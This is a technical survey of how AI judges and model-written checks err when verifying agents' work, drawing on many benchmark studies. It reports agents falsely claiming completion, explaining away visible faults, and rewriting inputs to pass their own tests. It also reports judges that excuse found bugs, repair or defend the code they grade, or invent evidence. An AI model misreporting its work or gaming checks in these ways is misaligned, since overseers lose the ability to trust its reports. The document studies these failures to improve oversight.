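In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. One banking task allowed the worker to look up a customer's past disputes, but the model's check left that tool off its list of allowed tools, so it failed all nine correct solutions. In a shopping task, a check identified office items by keywords that didn't cover headphones, and it also failed all nine.

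The models had tested their checks, but their tests could not reveal these mistakes. Some tried only solutions that happened to satisfy the unjustified condition. Others submitted the check without ever getting a correct solution to pass, sometimes because they had reached their limit on test runs. Yin and colleagues suggest changing something the task leaves open, such as which permitted tool the worker uses, and confirming that the check still passes, but they did not test this remedy.

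In a loop, a check that rejects everything keeps the worker revising until it reaches the round limit. The program that runs the loop can watch for a check that has failed in every round while the other evidence has become favourable. If it finds one, it should examine that check before asking for another revision.

Checks from established benchmarks can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues removed 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passed.

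Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve such checks by giving the model three aids:

- **Evidence list:** the model learns exactly what the check will receive. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the model must declare it unchecked and must not invent a substitute.
- **Rule library:** the model can search 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations for obligations that the task leaves unstated.
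- **Writing principles:** nine short rules tell the model, for example, to check outcomes and ignore implementation details, and to make each condition as loose as it can be while still catching wrong work.

The judge also uses the evidence list to resolve conflicts between sources. If the conversation and the database differ, the judge relies on the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

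Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the benchmarks' own verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted missing verdicts as errors. Veritas beat seven ordinary coding agents running the same model on all four benchmarks that score work by execution. On customer-service tasks it scored 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of the other agents, and on Terminal-Bench it scored 0.47, compared with 0.39. But only 45% of the reference solutions passed its Terminal-Bench checks.

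The writing principles mattered most. Without them, kappa on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same coding agent reached with none of the aids. The extra information led the model to write more conditions, which rejected more correct work. Long lists of acceptance criteria also made the judges that Asgari and colleagues tested reject more correct work.

The way Veritas tests its checks may also contribute to their strictness. The system runs some new checks on a state known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, and has the model rewrite any check that this state passes. This catches checks that are too lenient, but an equally simple test for checks that are too strict would need a correct solution, which does not exist yet.

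When no reference answer exists, the judge can create a small problem whose answer is known. In one scientific task, the worker had to write a program that locates damage on a plate. An ordinary agent's check tested only the program's interface and accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The Veritas check placed damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

The same idea works for Kestrel Books. On a copy of the table, the judge could add a completed payment of €100, a refused payment of €50 and a refund of €20, all dated May 2025. Correct code should report €80 more than before. The code from round 2 would report €170 more, and code that looks for "refunded" would report €100 more. The judge needs the handbook's definition to work out the €80, but not the true net sales.

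### Settling conflicts between checks

If model-written checks disagree, at least one must be wrong. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a vote. Its agent solves programming-contest problems, which come with a few public examples and many hidden tests. The agent generates up to 32 more inputs per problem and then needs the correct output for each.

To get these outputs, the agent has a model write 16 simple brute-force programs for the problem. These programs would be too slow for the contest, but they are easier to write correctly than fast ones. The agent keeps an input as a test only if at least 9 of the 16 programs return the same output. It runs these tests only on solutions that have already passed the public examples.

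If each program is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least 9 are right is:

Σ_{k=9}^{16} C(16, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(16−k) ≈ 93%

Here C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of 16. In most of the other cases, the wrong programs would also disagree with one another, so the agent would discard the input. The weak point is the assumption that the programs make errors independently, since all 16 may misread the problem in the same way.

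The agent can also test a single idea before it writes a full solution, for example by running a few lines of code to look for a small case in which a proposed shortcut fails. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the whole system raised the share of solved problems on LiveCodeBench Pro from 25.8% to 48.5%, a gain that also reflects its memory of corrections from earlier problems. With the weaker GPT-4o, the share rose only from 5.4% to 10.2%.

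### When a check is worth its cost

An additional check pays off if the wrong answers it prevents cost more than the check and its false rejections:

w × d × L > c + (1 − w) × f × K

- w is the share of work that is wrong when it reaches the check.
- d is the share of that wrong work that only this check catches.
- L is the loss from delivering a wrong answer.
- c is the cost of running the check.
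- f is the share of correct work that only this check refuses.
- K is the cost of such a refusal.

Suppose 40% of the work is wrong, and a query by the judge costs $0.05 and catches a further 10% of the wrong work. The query also rejects 5% of correct work, and each of these rejections costs $0.07, roughly the price of one more round in DS-STAR. The query is then worth running if a wrong answer costs more than about $1.30. A model-written test with the same price and catch rate might reject half of the correct work in every round. If each such rejection wastes $1 because the loop runs to its limit, the test is worth running only if a wrong answer costs at least $8.75. The threshold is higher if the extra rounds also spoil correct answers.

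| Kind of check | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, as in RADAR | On every operation it covers, since it costs almost nothing | Misses a wrong scope or definition |
| Query or recomputation by the judge | When a wrong answer matters and the output doesn't settle the question | Repeats the worker's misunderstanding |
| Exploration of a repository | When a patch depends on code elsewhere and the tests cannot run | Misses behaviour that only running the code would show |
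| Model-written test | When many attempts or rounds can reuse it and at least one known correct case passes | Rejects correct work |
| Vote among several programs | When a slow, simple method can compute the answer and errors are expensive | All the programs share one mistake |

The checks that take the least compute should run first, so that the heavier ones run only on work that has passed them. If the work fails a fixed rule, the judge can usually send it straight back. If it fails a model-written test, the judge should first examine the test itself, unless other correct work has already passed that test.

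## How often judges are wrong, in both directions

An accuracy figure counts false acceptances and false rejections together. The table below sorts the 200 verdicts of the invented judge from the first section by whether the judge accepted the work and whether it should have.

| | Work is wrong or incomplete | Work is correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 18 (false acceptances) | 72 |
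| Judge refuses it | 102 | 8 (false rejections) |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

This judge is right 174 times, an accuracy of 87%. A second judge could reach the same accuracy by passing 26 wrong states and rejecting no correct ones, and a third by passing 2 wrong states and rejecting 24 correct ones. If each judge's errors were independent from one state to the next, the chance of passing at least one of four unfinished states, and so stopping too early, would be 48% for the first judge, 62% for the second and under 7% for the third. The third would also reject 30% of correct solutions.

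Accuracy is most misleading when nearly all states are unfinished. DS-STAR took 5.6 rounds on average on DABstep's hard tasks. If only the last state of each run were complete, a judge that always answered "insufficient" would be right about 82% of the time but would never stop the loop.

Other summary scores have the same weakness. One judge in *trajectory-judge* (2026), built on a small model with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.852 for detecting faults in agents' runs. F1 combines the share of faulty runs a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are right. This judge found 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean run. Its score was high only because most of the test runs were faulty. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 5% of its alarms would be right. The model judge in the desktop comparison by Wei and colleagues made 25 errors in 120 tasks, but that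 total doesn't show how many were false acceptances.

### Wrong results that DS-STAR delivered

The audit by Yan and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often DS-STAR's own judge is wrong. They ran DS-STAR on all 1,054 tasks of KramaBench, DA-Code and DABstep, and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of these (69.8%), the agent had made a silent error, delivering a wrong result that looked normal. It delivered nothing in 84 of the 1,054 runs, so silent errors made up 41.8% of the 970 results it delivered.

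Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one of five categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Share of delivered results | Example for Kestrel Books |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | The code includes payments from July |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | A join counts one shop twice |
| Wrong calculation | 11.8% for the last three together | The code adds refunds instead of subtracting them |
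| Wrong output | | The answer lists monthly totals instead of one figure |
| Fabricated or unsupported data | | The code fills a gap in the table with a made-up amount |

The 405 silent errors are not a count of false acceptances. Some of these runs may have reached the test's 25-round limit without the judge ever passing the work. In others, the finalizer may have introduced the error.

The audit also leaves out some wrong work. A perfect run earned one point, but the 474 runs that scored above zero earned only about 430 points in total, so some of them were partly wrong. Yan and colleagues examined only failed runs, so their figures don't show how often the judge rejected correct work.

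The auditors had a stake in the result because they built RADAR, a competing system. That stake matters little for the 580 zero scores, which follow from the benchmarks' own scoring. Sorting the failures took more judgment, and the paper doesn't say who did it or how often the raters agreed. The choice of worker also matters, since all the runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Still, DS-STAR did better than the five other existing agents. Silent errors and missing results together affected 46.4% of its runs, compared with up to 83.0% for the other five.

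### A model judging its own specifications

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error only if they know both the judge's verdict on each piece of work and whether the work is actually correct. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) provides both for formal specifications, which state in precise logic which inputs a program must handle and which outputs are correct. A tool called a verifier can then prove that code meets the specification, but the proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

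GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. In one problem, the program had to split a range of whole numbers into pairs whose two numbers share no divisor above 1. The model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

The researchers set aside 54 specifications that didn't compile and asked the same model to judge the other 527, giving it the problem, a few test cases and the specification each time. They compared its verdicts with the results of about 230 tests per problem, some of which came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs.

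| | Specification is wrong | Specification is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 49 (25.7%) | 310 (92.3%) |
| Judge refuses it | 142 (74.3%) | 26 (7.7%) |
| Total | 191 | 336 |

The judge's accuracy was 86%, but it passed a quarter of the wrong specifications. Only 14% of the specifications it passed were wrong, because most of the specifications were right. If only one in five had been right, then at the same error rates more than half of the specifications it passed would have been wrong. A coding agent's loop is closer to this case, since most of the states it produces are incomplete.

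The tests are a strong reference, particularly for the wrong specifications, each of which failed at least one test. A specification that passed every test could still be wrong in some untested case, so the judge may have passed more than 49 wrong ones. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the first few dozen tests of each kind exposed nearly all the failures that the full set did, which suggests the undercount is small.

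### A last check on customer-service agents

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, studied the software that surrounds a model, plans its work and checks its results. Their tasks were customer service requests, such as exchanging an order or issuing a refund, not coding. After the agent finished, the same model judged the result and could withhold it. The judge was given at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not query the database. The benchmark's hidden check determined whether the result was actually correct.

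In 229 retail episodes, the judge rejected 83 of the 137 invalid results (61%) and 16 of the 92 correct ones (17%). It did not reject the other 54 invalid results, but only 48 of these count as false passes, because in the other six the agent never claimed to be finished.

Zhang and colleagues report that the judge cut false passes from 57.21% to 20.96%. These percentages are shares of all 229 episodes:

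- **Without the refusals:** (48 + 83) / 229 = 57.21%
- **With the refusals:** 48 / 229 = 20.96%

Of the 131 invalid results that the agent presented as finished, the judge passed 48, a false acceptance rate of 37%. About 39% of the results the judge passed were wrong, compared with about 59% without the judge. The check cost less than one cent per episode and reduced the share of wrong results, but a pass was not a reliable sign that a result was valid.

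The rates varied with the setting. In a small trial on airline tasks, the judge again refused 61% of invalid results (25 of 41), but it refused 41% of correct ones (7 of 17). When the retail agent had planning, memory and other aids, the judge refused only 42% of invalid results (38 of 91) and 10% of correct ones (5 of 51).

This experiment measured the judge's verdicts but, unlike a coding loop, gave the agent no second attempt after a rejection. The judge ran after the agent had acted, so a rejection could not undo a mistaken refund.

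### One judge, 35 coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured both error rates on software patches. The patches came from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that people have run with many different models. Each version had attempted the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but could not explore or run the code. Li compared their verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests.

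| Judge | Wrong patches passed, median over the 35 agents | Lowest and highest rate for a single agent | Correct patches refused, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol was stricter than the other two judges and better at telling correct work from incorrect work. Its two median error rates add up to about 62%, compared with about 75% for Gemini and 100% for a coin flip.

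Judges' error rates vary more with the agent being judged than with the choice of judge. With the same prompt and the same issues, GPT-6 Sol passed 2% of one agent's wrong patches and 69% of another's. Stronger agents' mistakes were harder to catch. Li found that, on the same issues, judges passed wrong patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. Eight versions of a second coding agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. This correlation doesn't prove that a better agent causes the judge to err, but a team that upgrades its agent can't assume that the judge's old error rates still hold.

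In Li's data, the judges also accepted wrong patches more often on hard issues. They were 38 to 48 percentage points more likely to pass a wrong patch when no other agent had solved the issue than when every other agent had. Adjusting for the agent and the repository reduced the gap to 20 to 24 points.

The reference in Li's study is weaker than the one for specifications. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the stronger ones. Some of the "correct" patches that Li's judges rejected may therefore have been wrong, which would make the actual false rejection rates lower than those measured. The judges may also have accepted wrong patches that the original tests counted as correct.

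False acceptance was much rarer in a set of web-browsing tasks that Li also analysed, where experts labelled 1,106 runs. One judge based on GPT-4o passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of the failed runs, depending on the agent. But even these labels are uncertain, since two experts agreed on only 89% of the runs they both labelled.

Judges seem to do worse when the only failures in a test are ones the agent presents as successes. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five judges to tell such failures from real successes in customer-service tasks. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUC above 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of these models are now old, and an AUC doesn't give the error rates for a yes-or-no verdict.

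### Few measurements of unfinished work

All these studies tested judges on finished work, but a judge in a loop mostly sees unfinished work, and few researchers have measured judges' errors on it. No study in this section labels every round of a coding or data-analysis loop as sufficient or insufficient and compares those labels with a separate judge's verdicts.

Error rates measured on finished work can't replace rates for unfinished work, because unfinished states differ in difficulty. Suppose a judge passes 2% of the states that contain no answer yet, like round 1 of the Kestrel Books example, and 40% of those with a plausible wrong answer, like round 2. If a run produces four states of the first kind and one of the second, the judge's false acceptance rate is (4 × 2% + 40%) / 5 = 9.6%. A test on finished answers would show 40%. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing at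 least one of the five states is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.60, or about 45%. The 9.6% average understates the risk for the whole run, most of which comes from the one plausible wrong answer.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) provides the closest measurement. An agent repeatedly edited a website to get more visitors to sign up, and a simulation of visitors measured the true effect of each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes had no effect or made things worse. In one version of the loop, a stronger model judged each change. It read the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts, and its instructions were to refuse by default. Still, 44% of the changes it accepted made the results worse, and it refused 38% of the real improvements.

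The 44% is a share of accepted changes, so it is not a false acceptance rate. The judge also had to decide whether a change was an improvement, not whether the work was complete. The study is a small pilot, and Park and Choi call their paper a preliminary draft. Their second task is closer to ordinary coding, because the files showed whether the work met its specification. On that task the same judge accepted no false improvements. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge needs to see the facts its verdict depends on.

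*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) checked judgments of unfinished work against the truth, but the judgments were workers' reports on their own progress. In customer-service tasks, agents had to end each message with a label for the current stage, and the researchers determined the correct label from the state of the system. GPT-6 Astra's label was right in all 726 mid-task reports, but in only 48.1% of the 135 reports made after the task was complete. These figures ignore a formatting fault that would have made every report unreadable to a strict program. All the wrong labels after completion named an earlier stage, so a loop that relied on these reports would not have stopped early but would often have kept working on a finished task.

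Other models made the opposite mistake. Five were least accurate in the middle of a task. Of their wrong but readable labels there, 10% to 18% marked the task as complete, and the rest placed it at a stage it had already passed.

Whether a model says its work is finished can also depend on the situation, even when the state of the work is the same. In scripted tests by Wang and colleagues, nine models falsely reported completion in 6.2% of unfinished states. The rate rose to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool that the next step needed and assigned that step to another system. A coding agent may face a similar situation when it can't run the tests itself and expects a later build to run them.

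### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table compares the studies that report how often a judge refused correct work.

| Study | Work | Judge | Evidence shown | Reference | Wrong work not refused | Correct work refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Formal specifications | GPT-5.3-Codex, also the worker | Problem, a few tests, specification | About 230 tests per problem | 26% | 8% |
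| Li | Software patches | Three models, tested separately | Issue and patch | Benchmark's tests, known to miss errors | 40% to 66% (medians) | 10% to 22% (medians) |
| Zhang and colleagues, retail | Customer service | The worker's own model | Up to eight shortened messages | Hidden check of the outcome | 39% | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, airline | Customer service | The worker's own model | Up to eight shortened messages | Hidden check of the outcome | 39% | 41% |
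| Park and Choi | Website changes, judged each round | A stronger, separate model | Files, edits, earlier verdicts | Simulated visitors | Not comparable (44% of accepted changes were harmful) | 38% |

An average of these rates would not describe any real judge. The studies differ in task, model, evidence and reference, so nobody can tell which difference explains the gap between 26% and 66%. Li's verdicts, about 8,700 per judge, would also far outweigh the 527 specifications and 229 retail episodes. Even within Li's study, where only the worker agent changed, the rates varied too much for the median to predict the result for a new agent.

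The references used to check judges also introduce errors. A test suite that misses faults passes some wrong work, and a strict check may reject acceptable work. Li found that one judge ranked two customer service agents in the opposite order from the benchmark. The judge had penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's score ignored. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the procedure matters to the user.

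In every row with two comparable rates except the airline trial, the judge was more likely to accept wrong work than to reject correct work. But the prompt can reverse this pattern, as it did for GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's test, and the model-written checks that Yin and colleagues tested also erred mainly by rejecting correct work. A team therefore can't tell from published rates even which mistake its own judge will make more often.

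## Why judges accept wrong work, and what reduces it

A judge can accept wrong work even when it has good evidence and a clear question. It may find a fault and excuse it, rely on a check that is easier than the task, defer to someone else's opinion or share the worker's misunderstanding. Repeated revision adds another risk, because the work can become more acceptable to the judge without becoming more correct.

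### Faults that the judge finds and excuses

Anthropic observed this leniency while developing its system for building whole applications. In early runs, Claude found real problems in the work, then dismissed them as minor and approved it. It also tested superficially, so it often missed subtle bugs.

Using a separate agent as the judge did not eliminate this leniency, because that agent was also a language model and inclined to be generous to model-written work. The engineer therefore read the judge's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to address them, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. In the design experiments, the engineer also gave the judge examples with a detailed breakdown of each score, which brought its grades closer to the engineer's own taste and made them drift less from round to round.

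The tuned judge caught faults that a glance at the screen would miss. When the system built a music program, the judge reported after the first round that users could not drag clips along the timeline. After the second, it reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. It still missed small layout problems and awkward interactions. These are one engineer's observations, with no error rates. The same engineer wrote the prompt and decided which verdicts were wrong.

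*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a similar process. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, had a Qwen model judge whole code projects that other models had written from 104 specifications. The judge could run the code but often only read it. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or dismissed a failing test by arguing that the code's different behaviour was acceptable. The researchers revised the prompt several times and compared the judge's scores with the results of hidden tests.

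| Prompt | Problem that the new version addressed | Judge picked the best of up to four projects | Average test score (0 to 1) of projects it rated as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading the code without running it | 57.9% | 0.603 |
| 2 | Testing parts but never the whole program | 63.9% | 0.598 |
| 3 | Repairing or defending the worker's code | 62.4% | 0.620 |
| 4 | Reading far more code than necessary | 67.4% | 0.625 |
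| 5 | Remaining lapses, through many more detailed rules | 59.6% | 0.595 |

The judge got better at choosing among projects by the fourth version, but the longer list of rules in the fifth undid most of this gain. With about 100 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the effect of any single revision is uncertain. The last column matters more for a loop that has to decide when to stop, and it barely changed. Under every prompt, projects the judge rated as passing scored only about 0.6 on the hidden tests. Replacing the Qwen model with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 did not change this (0.615).

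A judge also becomes less useful as the worker improves. When the worker was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's applications were at the limit of what it could build alone, and the judge found significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could build more alone, so the judge became unnecessary overhead on tasks the worker could already handle, though it still helped with the hardest parts.

The cost rule for additional checks explains this change. In the earlier example, 40% of the work was wrong, and a query by the judge paid off if a wrong answer cost more than about $1.30. If only 4% is wrong, the threshold rises to about $13. It would be even higher if the better worker's mistakes were harder to catch, as they were in Li's study of 35 coding agents.

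### Checks that are weaker than the task

Some wrong work is accepted because it has passed a real check that tests less than the task requires. Two benchmarks document this in workers that decide for themselves when they are finished. Neither benchmark used a separate judge, but a judge that reads the worker's log sees the same checks and explanations.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 tasks, each requiring them to install the software behind a research paper on a new cloud machine. A hidden program then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. Five models attempted each task once, and 181 of the 255 attempts failed. In 102 of these failures, the agent stopped by itself, and in 60 of those 102 it reported success.

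Of the 102 agents, 86 had run a meaningful part of the software before stopping, but they had tested the wrong target, tested too little or missed a requirement. Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift". One case involved a paper on AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. The agent installed the paper's code library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The real experiment crashed because it needed a package that the toy model did not use.

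The hidden check for that task was also small, with 64 training examples and three training steps. It worked better because it followed the same path through the software as the real experiment. Similarly, in the Kestrel Books example, a test that checks only whether the code runs and prints a positive amount in euros would pass the wrong total of €48,300. A test on four invented payments would catch the error if one payment was a refund and another was refused.

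The agents were more reliable when they admitted incomplete work than when they claimed success. Of 33 agents that stopped and reported only partial success, 32 had failed. Of those that stopped and reported success, at least 45% were wrong. That minimum assumes that every other successful attempt in the benchmark ended with a report of success.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) found that agents' claims of success were weak evidence in longer projects too. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and each step is several hours of work on code that the agent has already written. Nine models attempted each task four times. In a sample of final reports, agents called the work complete, with no known gaps, in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. Such a report therefore lowered the probability that a step had failed only from 65% to 57%.

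How much a model's report that a step was complete could be trusted varied by model. Of the steps Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports were almost no evidence that a step had succeeded.

Many failing agents had seen evidence of the fault and explained it away. Zeng and colleagues describe three cases:

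- A program returned "not a number" where its documentation required 0. The agent accepted this because the previous version of the code did the same.
- An agent reversed the order of two inputs in an email command to satisfy a test that it had written itself. The correct order was in a specification in its workspace.
- A tool that checks for mismatched data types flagged 11 functions, and the agent decided that the warnings were acceptable.

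A judge could keep every such warning open until the worker fixes the problem or cites a requirement that allows the behaviour. The explanation in the first case would then fail, because matching the old code is not a requirement and the documentation contradicts the behaviour. Nobody has tested this rule in a loop, and it would slow down correct work that produces harmless warnings.

In the same benchmark, the attempts that passed tended to compare the work with something the agent had not written. One agent built a standard test suite for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and fixed the bugs it exposed. Another compared the new version of an old web application with the original, noticed that an unrequested upgrade had changed how the application responded, and reversed the upgrade. These are selected cases, so they don't show how much such comparisons raise the success rate.

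Data analysts often have something similar to compare their results with. If Kestrel Books' net sales for the first quarter are already in the company's accounts, the judge can change the dates in the worker's code and see whether it reproduces that figure. A mismatch would expose a wrong definition of net sales even if the worker and the judge both thought it was correct.

### Deference to a stated opinion

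A judge that can check work with tools does not necessarily rely on what it finds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect the result. The tasks came from five datasets and covered databases, files, web research, command-line work and software issues. Each judge evaluated about 980 pieces of work three times each, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

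A repeat of the test added one sentence to the judge's instructions, stating without evidence that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's first one. So if the judge had been right the first time, the verdict attributed to the expert was wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy without the claim | Correct verdicts overturned by a false claim | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true claim |
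|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

Opus was the most accurate judge when it didn't see the claim, but it was also the most easily misled by it. If the claim contradicted every correct verdict and supported every wrong one, Opus's accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges. Rates for single datasets ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest comes from only 47 verdicts. Every judge was more likely to give up a wrong verdict than a correct one, so the evidence offered some protection.

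#### How the verdicts changed

The researchers had a panel of three models, one of them Claude Opus 4.7, compare each judge's work with and without the claim. The panel assigned each harmful change to one of three types:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the claim. In one case it confirmed that a database migration had copied all 200 customer records, but failed the work because the expert had said so.
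- **Hallucination:** the judge invents evidence or a requirement. After finding nine files sorted correctly, one judge failed the work on the false theory that the agent had sorted them in the wrong copy of the folder.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stops at the first sign that the claim is right. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but created its own tables with 12 rows. Without a claim, the judge compared the row counts and rated the work 25% complete. When told that the work was complete, it never looked at the real tables and gave it 95%.

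Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful changes in the two Claude judges. The other two judges' errors were spread more evenly. These shares are approximate because models did the sorting.

Asking such a judge to investigate more is unlikely to help. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they had taken more steps. The extra steps may not have caused the changes, though, since difficult cases could lead to both.

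#### Claims of failure and claims of success

False claims of failure usually swayed the judges more than false claims of success. The table shows how many correct verdicts each kind overturned.

| Dataset | False claim of failure | False claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 21% | 36% |

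Only the last column shows false acceptances. Across all the datasets, a false claim of success turned between 12% and 28% of a judge's correct refusals into passes. The exception, SWE-bench Verified, is also the dataset most like a coding agent's ordinary work. Brown and colleagues suggest that the judges may have seen these public issues in training, or that passing tests in the agent's record made a claim of success more convincing. If the second explanation is right, coding loops are especially vulnerable to false claims, because the worker's record often contains both passing tests and a statement that the work is finished.

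#### What makes a claim persuasive

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed work and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error they contained. When told that all the listed errors were present, it marked 46% to 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22% to 24% when asked to check for them.

The effect also varied with the claimed source. It was 80% for a domain expert, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier language-model judge. Confident wording ("definitely") had almost three times the effect of cautious wording ("possibly"). The same claim had an effect of 77% in the judge's main instructions and 43% inside the agent's record.

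The judges changed 11% of their correct verdicts on average even when the added sentence came from someone who said they had only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete (or complete).

#### Attempts to reduce deference

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. The starting rates differ from Sonnet's rates in the first table, so only the changes within each row are informative.

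| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One line telling the judge that earlier verdicts may be unreliable and to decide from the evidence | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| A short guide drawn from the judge's past runs | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| A second pass that overturns a refusal if it cites no observed failure | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

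The single line worked best, but it also removed more than half of the helpful corrections. That loss is less serious than it seems, because only about a third of the helpful corrections in the study came from a better investigation. In the rest, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had or deferred to a claim that happened to be true. The line may also work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it with this kind of claim in mind.

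The second pass that Brown and colleagues tested did little, although over-trust should be easy to detect when a judge's own findings contradict its verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) argues that errors from bias can survive a check of the output alone, and it proposes having a different model audit the judge's reasoning. An auditor that can overturn acceptances as well as refusals would suit a coding loop better than that second pass.

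Whether an earlier verdict helps overall depends on how reliable it is. Let A be the judge's own accuracy and r the share of earlier verdicts that are right. Let G be the share of wrong verdicts that a true claim corrects, and H the share of correct verdicts that a false claim overturns. If claims that agree with the judge have no effect, and the two make their errors independently, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r × G − A × (1 − r) × H

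Given the rates in the first table, showing Opus an earlier verdict raises its accuracy only if more than about 66% of those verdicts are right. For Sonnet, the threshold is about 49%. A worker that always says it has finished is right only when its work is correct, which is rare in the middle of a loop.

### What to tell the judge about earlier opinions

These results favour giving the judge facts and withholding conclusions, at least until it has reached a verdict of its own.

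| Information | What the judge should receive |
|---|---|
| The worker's commands and their results | All that bear on the question |
| The worker's statement that the work is complete | Nothing |
| The worker's report of a failed check or a missing part | The specific problem, as something to confirm |
| An earlier refusal | The requirement in question, without the verdict or its source |
| An earlier acceptance | Nothing |

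Suppose an earlier judge rejected the Kestrel Books total because the code ignored refunds. The next prompt should ask whether the code subtracts refunds, rather than state that an expert found the refunds missing. The question directs the judge's attention to the problem without suggesting the answer.

DS-STAR's design already follows most of this advice, since its judge receives only the query, the plan, the code and the execution result. DataPRM, the data-analysis judge that runs its own checks, also receives its earlier verdicts. Brown and colleagues did not test how a judge responds to its own past verdicts, so the risk of including them is unknown.

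After the judge has decided, a program can compare its verdict with an earlier one. If they disagree, the program can ask the judge for one new observation that would settle the matter, and keep the judge's original verdict if it finds none. This would let the judge correct itself when it finds new evidence and prevent it from simply deferring to the earlier verdict, but the method needs testing.

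### Blind spots shared by worker and judge

Withholding the worker's opinion does not help if the judge would form the same opinion itself. Language models learn from similar data and make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

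Judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

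Ten judges (n = 10) with a correlation of ρ = 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more would help very little, since even an unlimited number with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among accurate frontier models, including those from different providers.

For a loop, the important figure is how often two judges pass the same wrong work. If each passes a share p of it, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

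P(both pass) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

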